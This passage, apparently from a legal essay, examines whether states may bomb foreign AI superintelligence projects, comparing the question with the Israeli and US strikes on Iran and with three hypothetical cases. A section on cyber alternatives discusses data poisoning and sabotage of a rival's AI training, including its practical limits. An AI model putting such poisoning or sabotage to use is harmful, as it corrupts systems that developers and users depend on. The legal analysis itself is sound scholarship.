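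Gill nevertheless says the Syrian raid is "perhaps" one of the unlawful uses of force that states may excuse. He also lists the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 and NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo in 1999. He thinks that in all three cases there was virtually no chance of a negotiated settlement, and the force was no greater than the emergency required. These conditions are close to necessity and proportionality, so the two limits may influence how governments react to a strike even if nobody believes it was self-defense.

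It is debatable whether the strike on Syria met his first condition. Israel had not asked the IAEA to inspect al-Kibar before bombing it, and the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, complained in 2008 that nobody had given his inspectors the intelligence in time to check it. Case A resembles al-Kibar in most respects, since both involve a hidden site in a small state, but the threatened state in Case A has at least asked for an inspection.

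### Iran in June 2025

Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, and bombs usually use uranium enriched to about 90 percent. By 2025 Iran was enriching to 60 percent, a level that has few civilian uses and takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. A 2015 agreement had kept Iran far below this level, but the United States withdrew from it in 2018.

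Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025. According to Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (2025), by the Israeli legal scholars Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, some 200 aircraft took part in the first wave. The attacks hit nuclear sites, missile factories and launchers, radar stations and airfields, and killed nuclear scientists and senior commanders. On June 22, American bombers struck the nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. A ceasefire followed on June 24. Iranian officials later put Iran's dead at more than 1,000. Iranian missiles and drones killed 28 civilians and an off-duty soldier in Israel, according to *Operation "Rising Lion"* (2026), from Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

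Israel set out its justification in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Danon and Sa'ar, 2025). Gideon Sa'ar, the foreign minister, called the operation "a measure of last resort" and the "last window of opportunity" to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. He cited intelligence that Iran had sped up secret weapons work, and an Iranian plan to build 10,000 ballistic missiles within three years. He did not mention Article 51, but the US Mission to the United Nations (2025) cited it in a letter of June 27 claiming collective self-defense of Israel. The US letter described the American strikes as "directed solely against the Iranian nuclear program" and asserted that "peaceful measures were exhausted".

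That assertion is hard to defend. American and Iranian negotiators had been meeting since April and had another round planned for June 15. Gill doubts that force was a last resort, mainly because the talks were continuing. Cohen and Shany reply that the prospects for a deal had dimmed, that President Trump's 60-day deadline had passed, and that the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its obligations the day before the attack. This argument is better than claiming that diplomacy was exhausted, since a state may break off talks that cannot succeed in time. But the state then has to show how much time there was, and neither government gave an estimate in its letter. The American claim is weaker still because Israel's attack had caused the talks to collapse by June 22.

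Governments also had an alternative they had not tried before the strikes. Under the 2015 agreement, Britain, France or Germany could trigger "snapback", which would restore UN sanctions without any risk of a veto. They started it on August 28, more than two months after the bombing. Xu (2025), in *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain*, regards snapback as the lawful course that the strikes impeded. It might well have failed, since Iran had expanded its enrichment under earlier UN sanctions, but governments could have tried it in June without killing anyone.

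The two operations differed more in proportionality than in necessity. American forces hit three sites connected with the danger the United States claimed to be averting, and then stopped. Israel's targets were much more varied. Gill judged the campaign as a whole, including the American bombing, and found the force "clearly excessive" if the aim was to degrade the nuclear program and bring Iran to an agreement, citing the attacks on the military leadership and the demands for unconditional surrender. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic, whom Cohen and Shany quote, could not see how occasional missiles from Iran's allies in Lebanon and Yemen could make it proportionate to bomb nuclear facilities and kill "the whole military leadership".

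Cohen and Shany defend the operation by assessing its proportionality as part of an existing war. They argue that Israel and Iran were already at war because Iran was substantially involved in attacks by Hezbollah, the Houthis and other armed groups, and had itself fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in 2024. In their view, Israel therefore did not need to suffer a new armed attack to justify a new operation. They accept that necessity and proportionality apply throughout a war, whereas Yoram Dinstein thought they governed only the initial decision to fight. But Cohen and Shany argue that a state already defending itself may escalate when the threat suddenly grows, even if the next attack is not imminent.

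The Israeli ministry agreed with Dinstein that the limits no longer applied. It also argued that Israel had met them even if they did apply. Its best evidence of proportionality is that Israel agreed to a ceasefire once it judged that it had neutralized the nuclear threat "for the time being". Stopping after twelve days counts in Israel's favor, since the International Court of Justice criticized the United States in the Nicaragua case for continuing long after the danger had passed. But the ceasefire does not explain why the operation needed so many kinds of target.

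### What the June strikes achieved

Force that cannot avert an attack is hard to call necessary. In June 2025, some critics said that Israel could not destroy Iran's nuclear program and might push Iran toward building a bomb. Cohen and Shany answered that the right of self-defense does not depend on the chance of success, since otherwise Poland would have had no right to resist Germany in 1939. Poland is a poor comparison because it was resisting an invasion already under way, and its alternative was to surrender. A state that attacks first to destroy a facility chooses the moment and the target, and if the facility's work will continue regardless, the strike does harm and achieves very little.

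Early American intelligence assessments suggested that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by months, according to Xu, while the Pentagon said in July 2025 that they had set it back by one to two years. The Pentagon's figure looks more plausible for enrichment itself, since Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, said shortly before the 2026 war that Iran was "not enriching right now", as Just Security reports. But Iran had accumulated a large stock of enriched uranium before the strikes, and estimates of how long it would take to rebuild the plants don't cover what happened to that stock.

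The IAEA put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent at 440.9 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs by the agency's usual yardstick if Iran enriched it further. Iran has kept inspectors away from the key sites since the attacks. In a report of September 1, 2026, the agency said that the figure dates from June 13, 2025, and that it cannot establish the material's current amount, form or location (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). In June 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, expected an interim agreement between the United States and Iran to bring the inspectors back (Pandey, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*, 2026). Four months later he was still asking the Security Council for access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

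Iran chose to shut the inspectors out, so Israel and the United States are not solely to blame, but they could have foreseen that Iran would do this. Before the strikes, inspectors could measure the most dangerous material in the country, and a government deciding whether force will avert a threat has to account for losing that knowledge.

### The campaign of 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The opening strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader, and Iran retaliated against American forces and several neighboring states. According to *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026), the war had killed nearly 2,000 people across the region by the end of March. Just Security reports that American missiles hit a school and killed about 170 people, most of them children. Iran's foreign minister, Araghchi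 (2026), complained to the UN that attacks on a heavy water plant and a uranium processing site, and repeated strikes near the working nuclear power station at Bushehr, violated Resolution 487. A ceasefire took effect on April 8.

The nuclear program was now one aim among many. Ambassador Michael Waltz wrote in the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) that the United States was protecting its forces, its allies and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and again that peaceful measures had been "attempted and exhausted". Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's Legal Adviser, gave a longer account on April 21 in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), which the Jewish Virtual Library reproduces. He listed the objectives as destroying Iran's offensive missiles, missile production, navy and other security infrastructure,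 and ensuring that Iran never had nuclear weapons. President Trump also spoke at times of regime change, though other officials denied that this was the goal.

Rubinstein argued that the armed conflict of June 2025 had never ended, so the United States did not need to apply necessity and proportionality again. He did not claim that an Iranian attack was imminent. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026), whose author also wrote the critique of Waltz's letter, shows how weak his authority was. Rubinstein relied on a 2016 speech by one of his predecessors, who had said only that a state need not reassess *imminence* before each action against an armed group it is already lawfully fighting. That same year, the US government stated that necessity and proportionality continue to limit self-defense during an armed conflict. Trump had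 also declared in June 2025 that the war was over. Even if the argument were sound, it would not help the threatened state in Case A, B or C, which is not at war with the host state.

Necessity was harder to show than it had been in 2025. Omani mediators said just before the attack that technical talks were to continue the following week. Cohen and Shany had defended the June operation, but in *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (Just Security, 2026) they thought Israel's case was weaker on both limits. The earlier bombing had set back the nuclear program, so the threat was less urgent, and the ceasefires made it hard to argue that an Iranian attack was still going on. They found the independent American claim "even more tenuous".

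The wider aims should also have changed the judgment on proportionality, but few critics discussed this at length because most had already decided that there was no armed attack and no necessity. D'Alessandra treats regime change as unlawful however much force is used, so the proportionality test does not apply to it. Rubinstein addressed proportionality as a fallback, writing that a state may use the force reasonably needed to deter future attacks, or to "decisively end the conflict". Almost any campaign against a persistent enemy would meet that standard, which is the danger Nolte saw in letting governments choose their aims. Destroying a navy cannot be proportionate to stopping enrichment, but a government can make it look proportionate by claiming the aim of ending Iran's ability to threaten anyone, which goes far beyond halting an attack.

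Governments judged the operation less harshly than lawyers did. Canada and Australia supported it within hours, Germany and Japan declined to judge whether it was legal, Spain and Italy said it was not, and China and Russia condemned it. Cohen and Shany suggest that some states regard such a war as illegal but legitimate, or believe that no rule can forbid a state to preserve itself. "Aggression, Plain and Simple" (*Just Security*, 2026), a reply to them, calls the war aggression and disputes that it shows any need to loosen the law. Mild reactions are weak evidence that the law has changed, as Gill said of Syria, and some governments plainly did not want to quarrel with Washington.

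### The case for acting early

The strongest case for these strikes begins with the risk that, once a hostile state has a nuclear weapon and a missile to carry it, attacking that state may bring on the catastrophe the attack was meant to prevent. Rubinstein therefore argues that the last effective opportunity to defend civilians comes before the enemy obtains the weapon, and that it would be absurd to make a state wait until a nuclear missile is ready for launch.

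Israel's situation strengthens the argument because its territory is small and Iran's leaders have called for its destruction for decades while arming groups on its borders. Cohen and Shany know of no other modern state that has pursued the elimination of another so openly and for so long, and they doubt that the threat of retaliation would reliably deter Iran. The Security Council did not remove the danger, so if the law still requires Israel to wait for an imminent attack, Israel's survival depends on Iran's restraint.

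This argument is serious, and calling it "preventive war" isn't enough to dismiss it. But it is hard to decide when the window is closing. Among the reasons for the timing of the June 2025 attack, Cohen and Shany mention that Israel had crippled Iran's air defenses the previous October and that Hezbollah was too weak to retaliate in force. Those advantages would have faded even if Iran had come no closer to attacking anyone. If a state may strike whenever its military advantage is about to shrink, it will often be able to claim that it has one last chance. In Case B, the threatened state could say that it must act before the great power finishes digging the underground site.

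The opportunity to strike can also return. After the June war, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced that Israel had removed two threats of annihilation, but Israel attacked again eight months later. If each strike only delays the threat, the defender needs a plan for using the delay, and diplomacy is the obvious one. The United States had less basis than most for saying that diplomacy had failed, because it had abandoned the agreement that limited Iran's enrichment.

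Gill would allow a state to act before an attack is close in time, but only if there is persuasive evidence that the enemy can soon launch a serious attack, that it has taken concrete steps to prepare for it, and that nothing else would prevent it. Israel's claim in June 2025 came closer to meeting these conditions than the American and Israeli claims of 2026, because in June 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent and its program had not yet suffered a major attack. Even so, Gill did not find that Iran was clearly preparing a nuclear attack or that the alternatives to force had run out.

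### How AI projects differ from enrichment plants

Like an enrichment program, a large AI project uses a great deal of electricity and depends on equipment that few companies can make and that can serve peaceful or military purposes. In both cases, rivals may fear that they will be unable to act once the project succeeds. These similarities explain why the case for striking AI projects so closely resembles the case for bombing Natanz, but the differences matter more for applying the necessity and proportionality limits.

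The threatened state in Case B has more to prove than Israel did about Iran. The effects of a nuclear bomb are well known, so the argument over Iran was about whether it would build one and whether it would use it. In Case B, respected researchers disagree about whether the project will produce a superintelligence at all, and nobody can test beforehand what such a system would do. Iran's leaders had also declared their hostility for decades, whereas the company in Case C wants to sell software.

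One difference between AI projects and nuclear facilities strengthens the case for striking AI projects. After a bomb is built, a government still has to decide to use it, and it can be deterred from doing so. Those who expect developers to lose control of a superintelligence think there may be no such period for deterrence, because the system could cause a disaster without anyone ordering an attack. If they are right, waiting is more dangerous than it was with Iran. But their argument depends on a contested prediction about AI, whereas it is a matter of record that no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

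Nuclear inspectors have treaties to enforce and decades of experience. They weigh uranium, seal containers and install cameras, and their board can declare a state in breach. No such regime exists for AI, although the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would create one. Unlike Iran, therefore, the host state in Case A breaks no inspection agreement by keeping foreigners out. The lack of a regime still helps the threatened state argue necessity in Case A, because it cannot fairly be told to rely on inspectors who do not exist. The necessity argument is weaker in Case C, where the host government has offered inspections. Bombing the campus first would lose the best available source of information, much as the strikes on Iran did.

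Finally, enriched uranium is harder to replace than a model. Enriching more uranium takes thousands of centrifuges months of work, but the weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about two terabytes at a common level of precision, so an engineer could copy them onto a portable drive. AI chips are scarcer, and destroying them could slow further training or prevent a state from running many copies at once, but it would not eliminate copies already stored elsewhere. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the missing 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, though that is a fixed quantity that inspectors could one day find and weigh. In Case B, after a strike on the three main training sites, the threatened state would still have to look for copies of the model, and its rival could make more overnight.

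## Whether there are alternatives to force

A government that wants to bomb an AI project must show that it cannot avert the danger peacefully. Under the Chatham House principles, as Wilmshurst explains them, peaceful means must "have been exhausted or be unavailable". Philosophers who write about the ethics of war use a similar standard called last resort. In *The Last of Last Resort*, Aloyo (2014) considers the most plausible version to be that a state must first exhaust every peaceful option with a reasonable chance of achieving its just cause. Even *Article XII* of MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence, which authorizes action against dangerous AI projects, directs states to treat such action as a last resort.

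### What a state has to try

A state does not have to try an alternative to force that is impractical, has no reasonable chance of averting the attack, or would work too late. For example, a government under missile fire need not open talks with the attacker.

A state must try a slow alternative to force if it could still work in time. Suppose sanctions would take nine months to persuade a host government to stop a training run. If the run will finish in six weeks, sanctions cannot stop it, and the threatened state may skip them. But if the run will take another eighteen months, the state has to try sanctions before it strikes.

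A state has an even weaker excuse for using force when it objects to the alternatives because they would harm its own interests. Sanctions hurt exporters in the state that imposes them, and a negotiated halt might end that state's lead in AI. But the ban on force would mean little if a government could ignore it whenever bombing would hurt its own country less, particularly since most of the dead would be in the host state. There must be some limit, because an alternative that damaged the threatened state as badly as the attack it fears would hardly be practical. Nobody argues that a state must give up a province to avoid an invasion, but losing exports is far less serious.

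A peaceful measure can be an alternative to force even if it works only in combination with others or removes the danger only for a time. If cutting off a supply of chips delays a project by six months, the threatened state has six more months to negotiate, and force is not yet necessary. So a government that rejects each alternative because it would not be enough by itself has not shown that it had no choice.

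The government's sincere belief that nothing else would work is also not enough. In *Oil Platforms*, the United States asked for "a measure of discretion" in deciding what its security required, and the International Court of Justice replied that the law of self-defense allowed none. The Court also counted the United States' failure to complain about the platforms against it, so a government worried about a foreign AI project should complain early.

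### Demands and inspections

A direct demand is the easiest alternative and takes only days. The threatened state tells the host government which project worries it, what it wants stopped and what evidence would reassure it. Even a refusal is informative, since a government that offers to open its records gives less cause for suspicion than one that denies a building exists. The main drawback is that a demand warns the host state, which might then speed up the training run or copy the model to other sites. This drawback is serious when the host does not know that anyone has discovered its project, but minor when it publishes the project's budget. The threatened state must also avoid threatening an unlawful strike if the host refuses, because the threat would itself be unlawful.

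The demand would carry more weight if the host state were breaking the law by letting the project continue. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They rely on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which states should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone measures against irreversible harm. This is an ambitious reading of the law. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle, and human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction, not the population of a threatened state elsewhere. Even if they are right, a duty to regulate gives other countries grounds to demand regulation, but no right to bomb the project.

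Inspection could establish what the project is doing. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because training the most advanced models takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. Intelligence agencies could look for undeclared chips through supply records, electricity use and whistleblowers. Inspectors could then check whether the chips were training a new model or only running existing ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will eventually do some of this checking, but until someone develops them, inspectors would probably need continuous physical access.

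An inspection can show that fears about the project were mistaken, or persuade the host government to suspend it, but it cannot by itself stop a training run that the host is determined to continue. Inspectors may also count the chips correctly and still not know how dangerous the model is. The host has reason to suspect inspectors of stealing its secrets, although choosing them from a neutral country would reduce that worry.

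No treaty gives any state the right to inspect a foreign AI project. The arrangements in late 2026 are mostly voluntary and serve other purposes. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The framework would give foreign governments no access, and testing so close to release comes too late for anyone who fears the training run itself.

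Some companies have given outsiders more access. The AI developer Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Its competitor OpenAI described agreements with four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). These arrangements suggest that a developer can let skilled outsiders in without revealing its secrets, which makes an inspection offer like the one in Case C more credible. But the companies chose the evaluators and can redact what they publish, so a frightened foreign government might not trust the results.

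Governments have promised less. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines. Neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) lists an agreed testing regime among the possible starting points. Even on that schedule, the framework would come too late for Cases A and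 C, though it might come in time for Case B, where most estimates allow at least a year.

Two governments can arrange an inspection visit without a treaty. The lack of an inspection regime makes a refusal more likely and leaves the threatened state with no neutral body to appeal to, but that state still has to ask for a visit.

### Sanctions and controls on chips

Sanctions are meant to make the host state lose more from the project than it gains. A government can stop buying the host's goods, freeze its officials' assets or refuse visas to its engineers, usually without special legal justification unless it has promised otherwise in a treaty. A threat of sanctions may work within weeks, but the sanctions themselves tend to take months or years to hurt, and they often fail even then. They are least promising against a government that expects superintelligence to make it rich and unassailable,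 because almost any loss of trade would look small by comparison.

Export controls on chips can slow the project even if its government does not change its mind. Very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print their finest features. The governments that license these exports can immediately block new orders for chips, machines or spare parts. They can do nothing about chips the project has already installed, so export controls are much better at preventing a training run planned for next year than at stopping one this month.

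Smugglers can also evade the controls, as they did to supply the chips in Case A. A large country may learn to make its own chips. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data rapidly increase what developers can achieve with a given amount of computation, so a project may need fewer chips than its rivals expect. Rented computing power is easier to cut off. In Case C, the two countries where the company rents it could order the providers to close its accounts within days. The company might then do all its training on its own campus, but this would be slower and give inspectors more time.

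### Action by the host state and the Security Council

When a private company runs the project, the most effective alternative to force is usually action by the company's own government. The government can cut off the company's electricity, seize its chips or order it to stop, all without violating another state's sovereignty. International law already prohibits a state from knowingly allowing others to use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states, a rule O'Meara applies to hackers.

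A determined government can stop an AI developer quickly, without a new AI law. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare. They returned on July 1. These models were already finished, though, and a company might fight harder to save a training run on which it had already spent billions.

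A host government may still lack the necessary powers, depend too heavily on the company, or believe its assurances. The company could also move the model abroad before an order takes effect. Some states and scholars would allow force on the territory of a host that is "unwilling or unable" to deal with a private group, but a government that needs a few weeks to get legal advice is not yet unwilling or unable. Host-state action is not an alternative when the host government runs the project itself, as in Cases A and B.

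The Security Council could order a state to suspend a project and admit inspectors, and it could require every UN member to impose sanctions. It can act within days when its permanent members agree. O'Meara thinks it may be unrealistic to turn to the Council over a particular cyberattack, because such attacks are fast and unpredictable. A training run lasts weeks or months, so governments could not give that reason for bypassing the Council. The subject would not be new to the Council either. On November 24, 2026, Guterres told it that countries should agree on common ways to evaluate and verify AI risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

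The veto makes binding Security Council action against a permanent member, or a state that one protects, practically impossible. Under the UN Charter, however, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommendations for settling it peacefully, so in theory the Council could recommend inspections in Case B over the great power's objection. But Council members have rarely applied that rule in recent decades, and the recommendation would not be binding. A state that expects a veto may reasonably say that the Council will not avert the danger. It would still be wise to present its evidence there, since a public refusal to answer it would strengthen the state's claim that talks had failed.

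### Cyber operations and the threatened state's own defenses

A state may also be able to interfere with the project without using force. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen examine data poisoning, in which hackers corrupt the data that an AI system learns from, as a way for the United States to slow China's progress. They think data poisoning is unlikely to count as a use of force. They also think Chinese AI development is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack, so they looked for measures that the United States could take without any right of self-defense.

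Corn and Jensen think the main legal obstacle to cyber sabotage is the rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another over matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. In their view, legality depends largely on the hackers' intent. Corrupting data to slow a program down may be lawful, but corrupting it to dictate the other government's choices may not be. Sabotage meant to make a great power give up superintelligence seems to be the second kind. But this is a poor reason to choose missiles instead, because any right of self-defense that would justify bombing a data center should also cover less harmful interference with its computers.

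The practical difficulties are greater. Hackers may need months to gain access to a well-protected project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to an earlier one if they discover the damage. Poisoning the data might produce a system that is harder to control, which would defeat the purpose if the original fear was loss of control. Interrupting the training run, for example by locking the engineers out of their network, avoids that problem but may delay the project by only a few weeks. If hackers damage the cooling system or power supply to cause a longer delay, the operation starts to resemble a physical attack. Many lawyers regard Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's centrifuges, as a use of force, although Corn and Jensen note that no state has said so.

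Hendrycks and colleagues are confident that rivals could covertly sabotage an AI project. If they are right, a state capable of such sabotage would struggle to show that it needed missiles. O'Meara's account implies the same, since he thinks a state may not use force when cyber operations short of force would effectively stop the attack.

Finally, the threatened state can protect itself at home. Repairing weaknesses in its own networks may make force unnecessary, as O'Meara argues, but only if this reliably and completely defeats the attack. In Case A, where the feared attack is on the air defenses and the power grid, engineers could disconnect the most important controls from outside networks and prepare to run them by hand. They could do some of this in six weeks, but nobody could be sure that it would stop a superintelligence, which might attack in an unexpected way. Barnett and Scher,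 researchers at MIRI, are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they point out that biological weapons, for example, seem much easier to build than to defend against. Defenses at home are therefore most useful against a specific, limited attack, and of little use if the fear is extinction.

### Whether there is time

People who favor early strikes can object that AI will develop too fast for these measures to work. Scher and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and produce a vastly more capable system within months or a few years. Sanctions and treaty negotiations might take as long. Meanwhile, better methods and more widely available chips would make the project harder to monitor, so a state that waited for diplomacy to fail could no longer know which targets to strike.

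The usual reply is that superintelligence probably needs an enormous computing site, which other governments can see. Barnett and Scher think rivals can probably observe AI projects fairly well now, because frontier training requires many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. Large sites commonly take a year or more to build, and their power lines, cooling equipment and chip orders are hard to hide. A government that watched a site being built without objecting, then announced six weeks before the end of training that it had no time to talk, would have caused much of the emergency itself.

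This reply is strong, but it has limits. Construction can be fast. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it had put 100,000 chips into operation in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days. Seeing a data center also does not show whether it is dangerous. Most are harmless, and no government can protest about all of them. A new training method could make an ordinary site dangerous long after everyone had stopped paying attention to it.

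The law of self-defense has no settled rule for a state that wasted its chances to use peaceful means. Under the law of state responsibility, a state cannot use the separate excuse of necessity if it contributed to the situation. The International Court of Justice relied on this rule in 1997 against Hungary, which had abandoned a dam project on the Danube. Wilmshurst's standard for self-defense requires that peaceful means be exhausted or unavailable, but it is less clear on whether a state may rely on unavailability that its own delay caused.

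Extending the rule applied against Hungary to self-defense would be too harsh. If an attack really is about to kill millions of people, they should not lose protection because their government was negligent the year before. A better approach is to treat the delay as evidence. A government that never asked for an inspection has little basis for saying the host would have refused, and its long silence suggests it did not consider the danger very serious. It would also have to use whatever time remained, even if that meant pursuing several alternatives at once. A state that discovered a hidden project late would not face the same suspicion.

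### Offering to stop as well

The state most likely to strike a superintelligence project may be building one itself. MAIM, for example, is a theory about rivals in a race. Such a state can offer to halt its own project if its rival does the same, an alternative to force that other states lack. If both stopped, the danger that supposedly justified the strike would be gone, or at least postponed.

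A state that stopped alone would not achieve this. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They thought that even a joint American and Chinese halt would last only a couple of years unless other countries joined. Guterres warned in September 2026 that isolated and unverifiable pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A state can therefore reasonably refuse to stop on its own and still be expected to propose a joint halt with inspections on both sides.

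The most common answer is that governments lack the political will for such a halt. A threatened state can say that it tried if its rival rejects a serious offer. But if it never makes an offer because its own leaders want to win the race, the alternative is available and they have chosen not to use it. A government may not kill people in another country to avoid losing a lead in AI.

A government might argue that its own project is safe and its rival's is not. This may be true, and good evidence would strengthen its case. But if it fears that nobody can control superintelligence, its own project poses the same threat to its rival, which could use the same reasoning to justify bombing it first. If it fears domination by its rival instead, a joint halt would prevent that too. A government that still preferred to strike would seem to be defending its lead, and self-defense does not allow force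 for that purpose.

A stronger objection to an agreed halt is that either side might continue in secret, and the side that honored the agreement could lose. The two governments could begin with something smaller than a halt. Barnett and Scher propose an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor dangerous AI development and stop it if governments later decide to. Rivals could start building this without agreeing on how dangerous superintelligence is. Building it would take time, so it suits a threat a year away much better than one six weeks away.

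The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for AI development to slow down, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed. An agreement that President Trump reached with several executives in September 2026 relied mainly on self-regulation. None of this is an offer from one government to another, but it makes it harder for a government to claim that a halt is unthinkable.

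### The alternatives in the three cases

Case A comes closest to meeting the last-resort test. The host government runs the project and refuses inspection. Sanctions would probably not work within the remaining six weeks, and new chip controls would not affect the 50,000 chips already in the converted factory. Because the project is secret, the threatened state has a good answer to the objection that it should have acted years ago.

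The threatened state cannot yet claim that force is its only option, because it estimates that the training run will last another six weeks and has so far asked only to inspect the site. It could demand that the host suspend training, set a short deadline and offer to let a neutral country send the inspectors. It could take its evidence to the Security Council, where the host has no veto, although a permanent member might protect it. It could also try to disrupt the run by hacking, perhaps with help from the engineer who defected, while it secured its own power grid. If all of this failed, force could become a last resort before the run ended. The state would not have to wait until the final day, because its six-week estimate could be wrong.

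In Case B, the claim fails. The great power has said that it would discuss a mutual halt and would accept inspections if its rivals did too. If the threatened state has a project of its own, it cannot reject those terms and then say that diplomacy is useless. It would have to make a detailed proposal, open its own sites to inspection and see how the great power responded. The veto rules out binding action by the SecurityCouncil, and sanctions might achieve little against so large an economy, but the two states can still talk directly. The underground site will not be ready for four years, and most estimates put superintelligence well before then, so the site does not shorten the time available.

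The threatened state's position in Case B would improve if the great power used the talks to gain time. A government does not have to keep negotiating until the model is finished. It could set dates for the first inspections and for a temporary pause in training, and treat repeated failures to meet them as evidence that the offer was not genuine.

Case C is easier. Foreign experts could be on the campus more than three months before the final training run begins, and the host government already has the legal power to suspend the project. The threatened state could show that government the company's own safety tests, which are unusually good evidence. It could also ask the two countries that rent out computing power to stop doing so. A strike now would be unlawful even if the company's model were as dangerous as the engineers who resigned believe.

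If the inspectors confirmed the danger and the host government still refused to act, the threatened state would have a stronger argument for using force. It would then have to consider sanctions, a complaint to the Security Council and interference with the company's computers, and would probably have several months to try them. The host might also change its mind once its own experts saw the inspectors' findings.

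## Which targets may be struck, and with how much force

Suppose that in Case A the host state ignores the deadline, the Security Council deadlocks and the hackers cannot get into the network. With every alternative exhausted and ten days of training left, force may have become a last resort. Even then, the threatened state may strike only a target that is part of the threat and whose destruction is likely to stop the attack, and it may use no more force than that takes.

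### The link between target and threat

A state may aim defensive force only at the attacker and at military targets connected with the attack, so it must first identify the attacker. This is often the hardest part in cyber conflict, because hackers disguise their attacks or route them through other people's computers. O'Meara thinks a state that cannot positively identify the source may not respond with force at all. An AI project is easier to trace while it is training a model, because a building with 50,000 chips stays in one place.

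It is harder to show that the building is a military target. Under humanitarian law, an object qualifies if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The converted factory in Case A probably qualifies, because the defense ministry runs it and officials have discussed using the system against the threatened state's air defenses. The campus in Case C almost certainly does not, because it makes commercial software and the fear is that the software will escape control. That danger does not make the campus a military target, just as a leaking tank that endangers a neighboring country does not make a chemical plant one.

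In Case B, the threatened state would have to show that each building is connected to the threat. A state acting in self-defense against a superintelligence must choose targets that help to produce or run it. It isn't enough that all fourteen data centers handle military logistics, though that might make them targets in an ordinary war between the two countries. The three main training sites clearly meet this test. The other eleven hold copies of the model, so they are connected to the threat only if the great power could use them to continue the project.

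### What a strike would destroy

An AI project needs chips, a model's weights, and people who know the methods. An airstrike on a data center reliably destroys only the chips. The developers can keep the weights elsewhere, and they and their competitors already know most of the methods.

The effect of destroying the chips depends on whether training has finished. Before training ends, any surviving copy of the model is unfinished, and the developers need another large cluster to complete it. Afterwards, they need only enough chips to run it, usually far fewer. A strike the day after training ends may therefore achieve much less than one the day before. The threatened state thus has a reason to attack early, but the last-resort rule requires it to use the time it has to try alternatives to force.

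Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a project could survive if its owners rebuilt the data center, moved training to another one, spread it over many sites, or put it underground. They base this on how developers build AI, and nobody has tested it by destroying a large training site. Some of these options are also slow, because chips at distant sites have to exchange a lot of data during training, and a state that has lost its best cluster may have to wait a long time for new chips.

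Even if the project never recovers, another developer may soon build the same system. A rough guide to how soon is the gap between the best closed models, which their owners keep to themselves, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download:

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* | Two open-weight models on December 3, 2026 | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 days for Amazon's Ergo |
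| Epoch AI, a research group | Overall capability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks, some with unpublished questions | 4–6 months on public ones, 8–10 on private ones |

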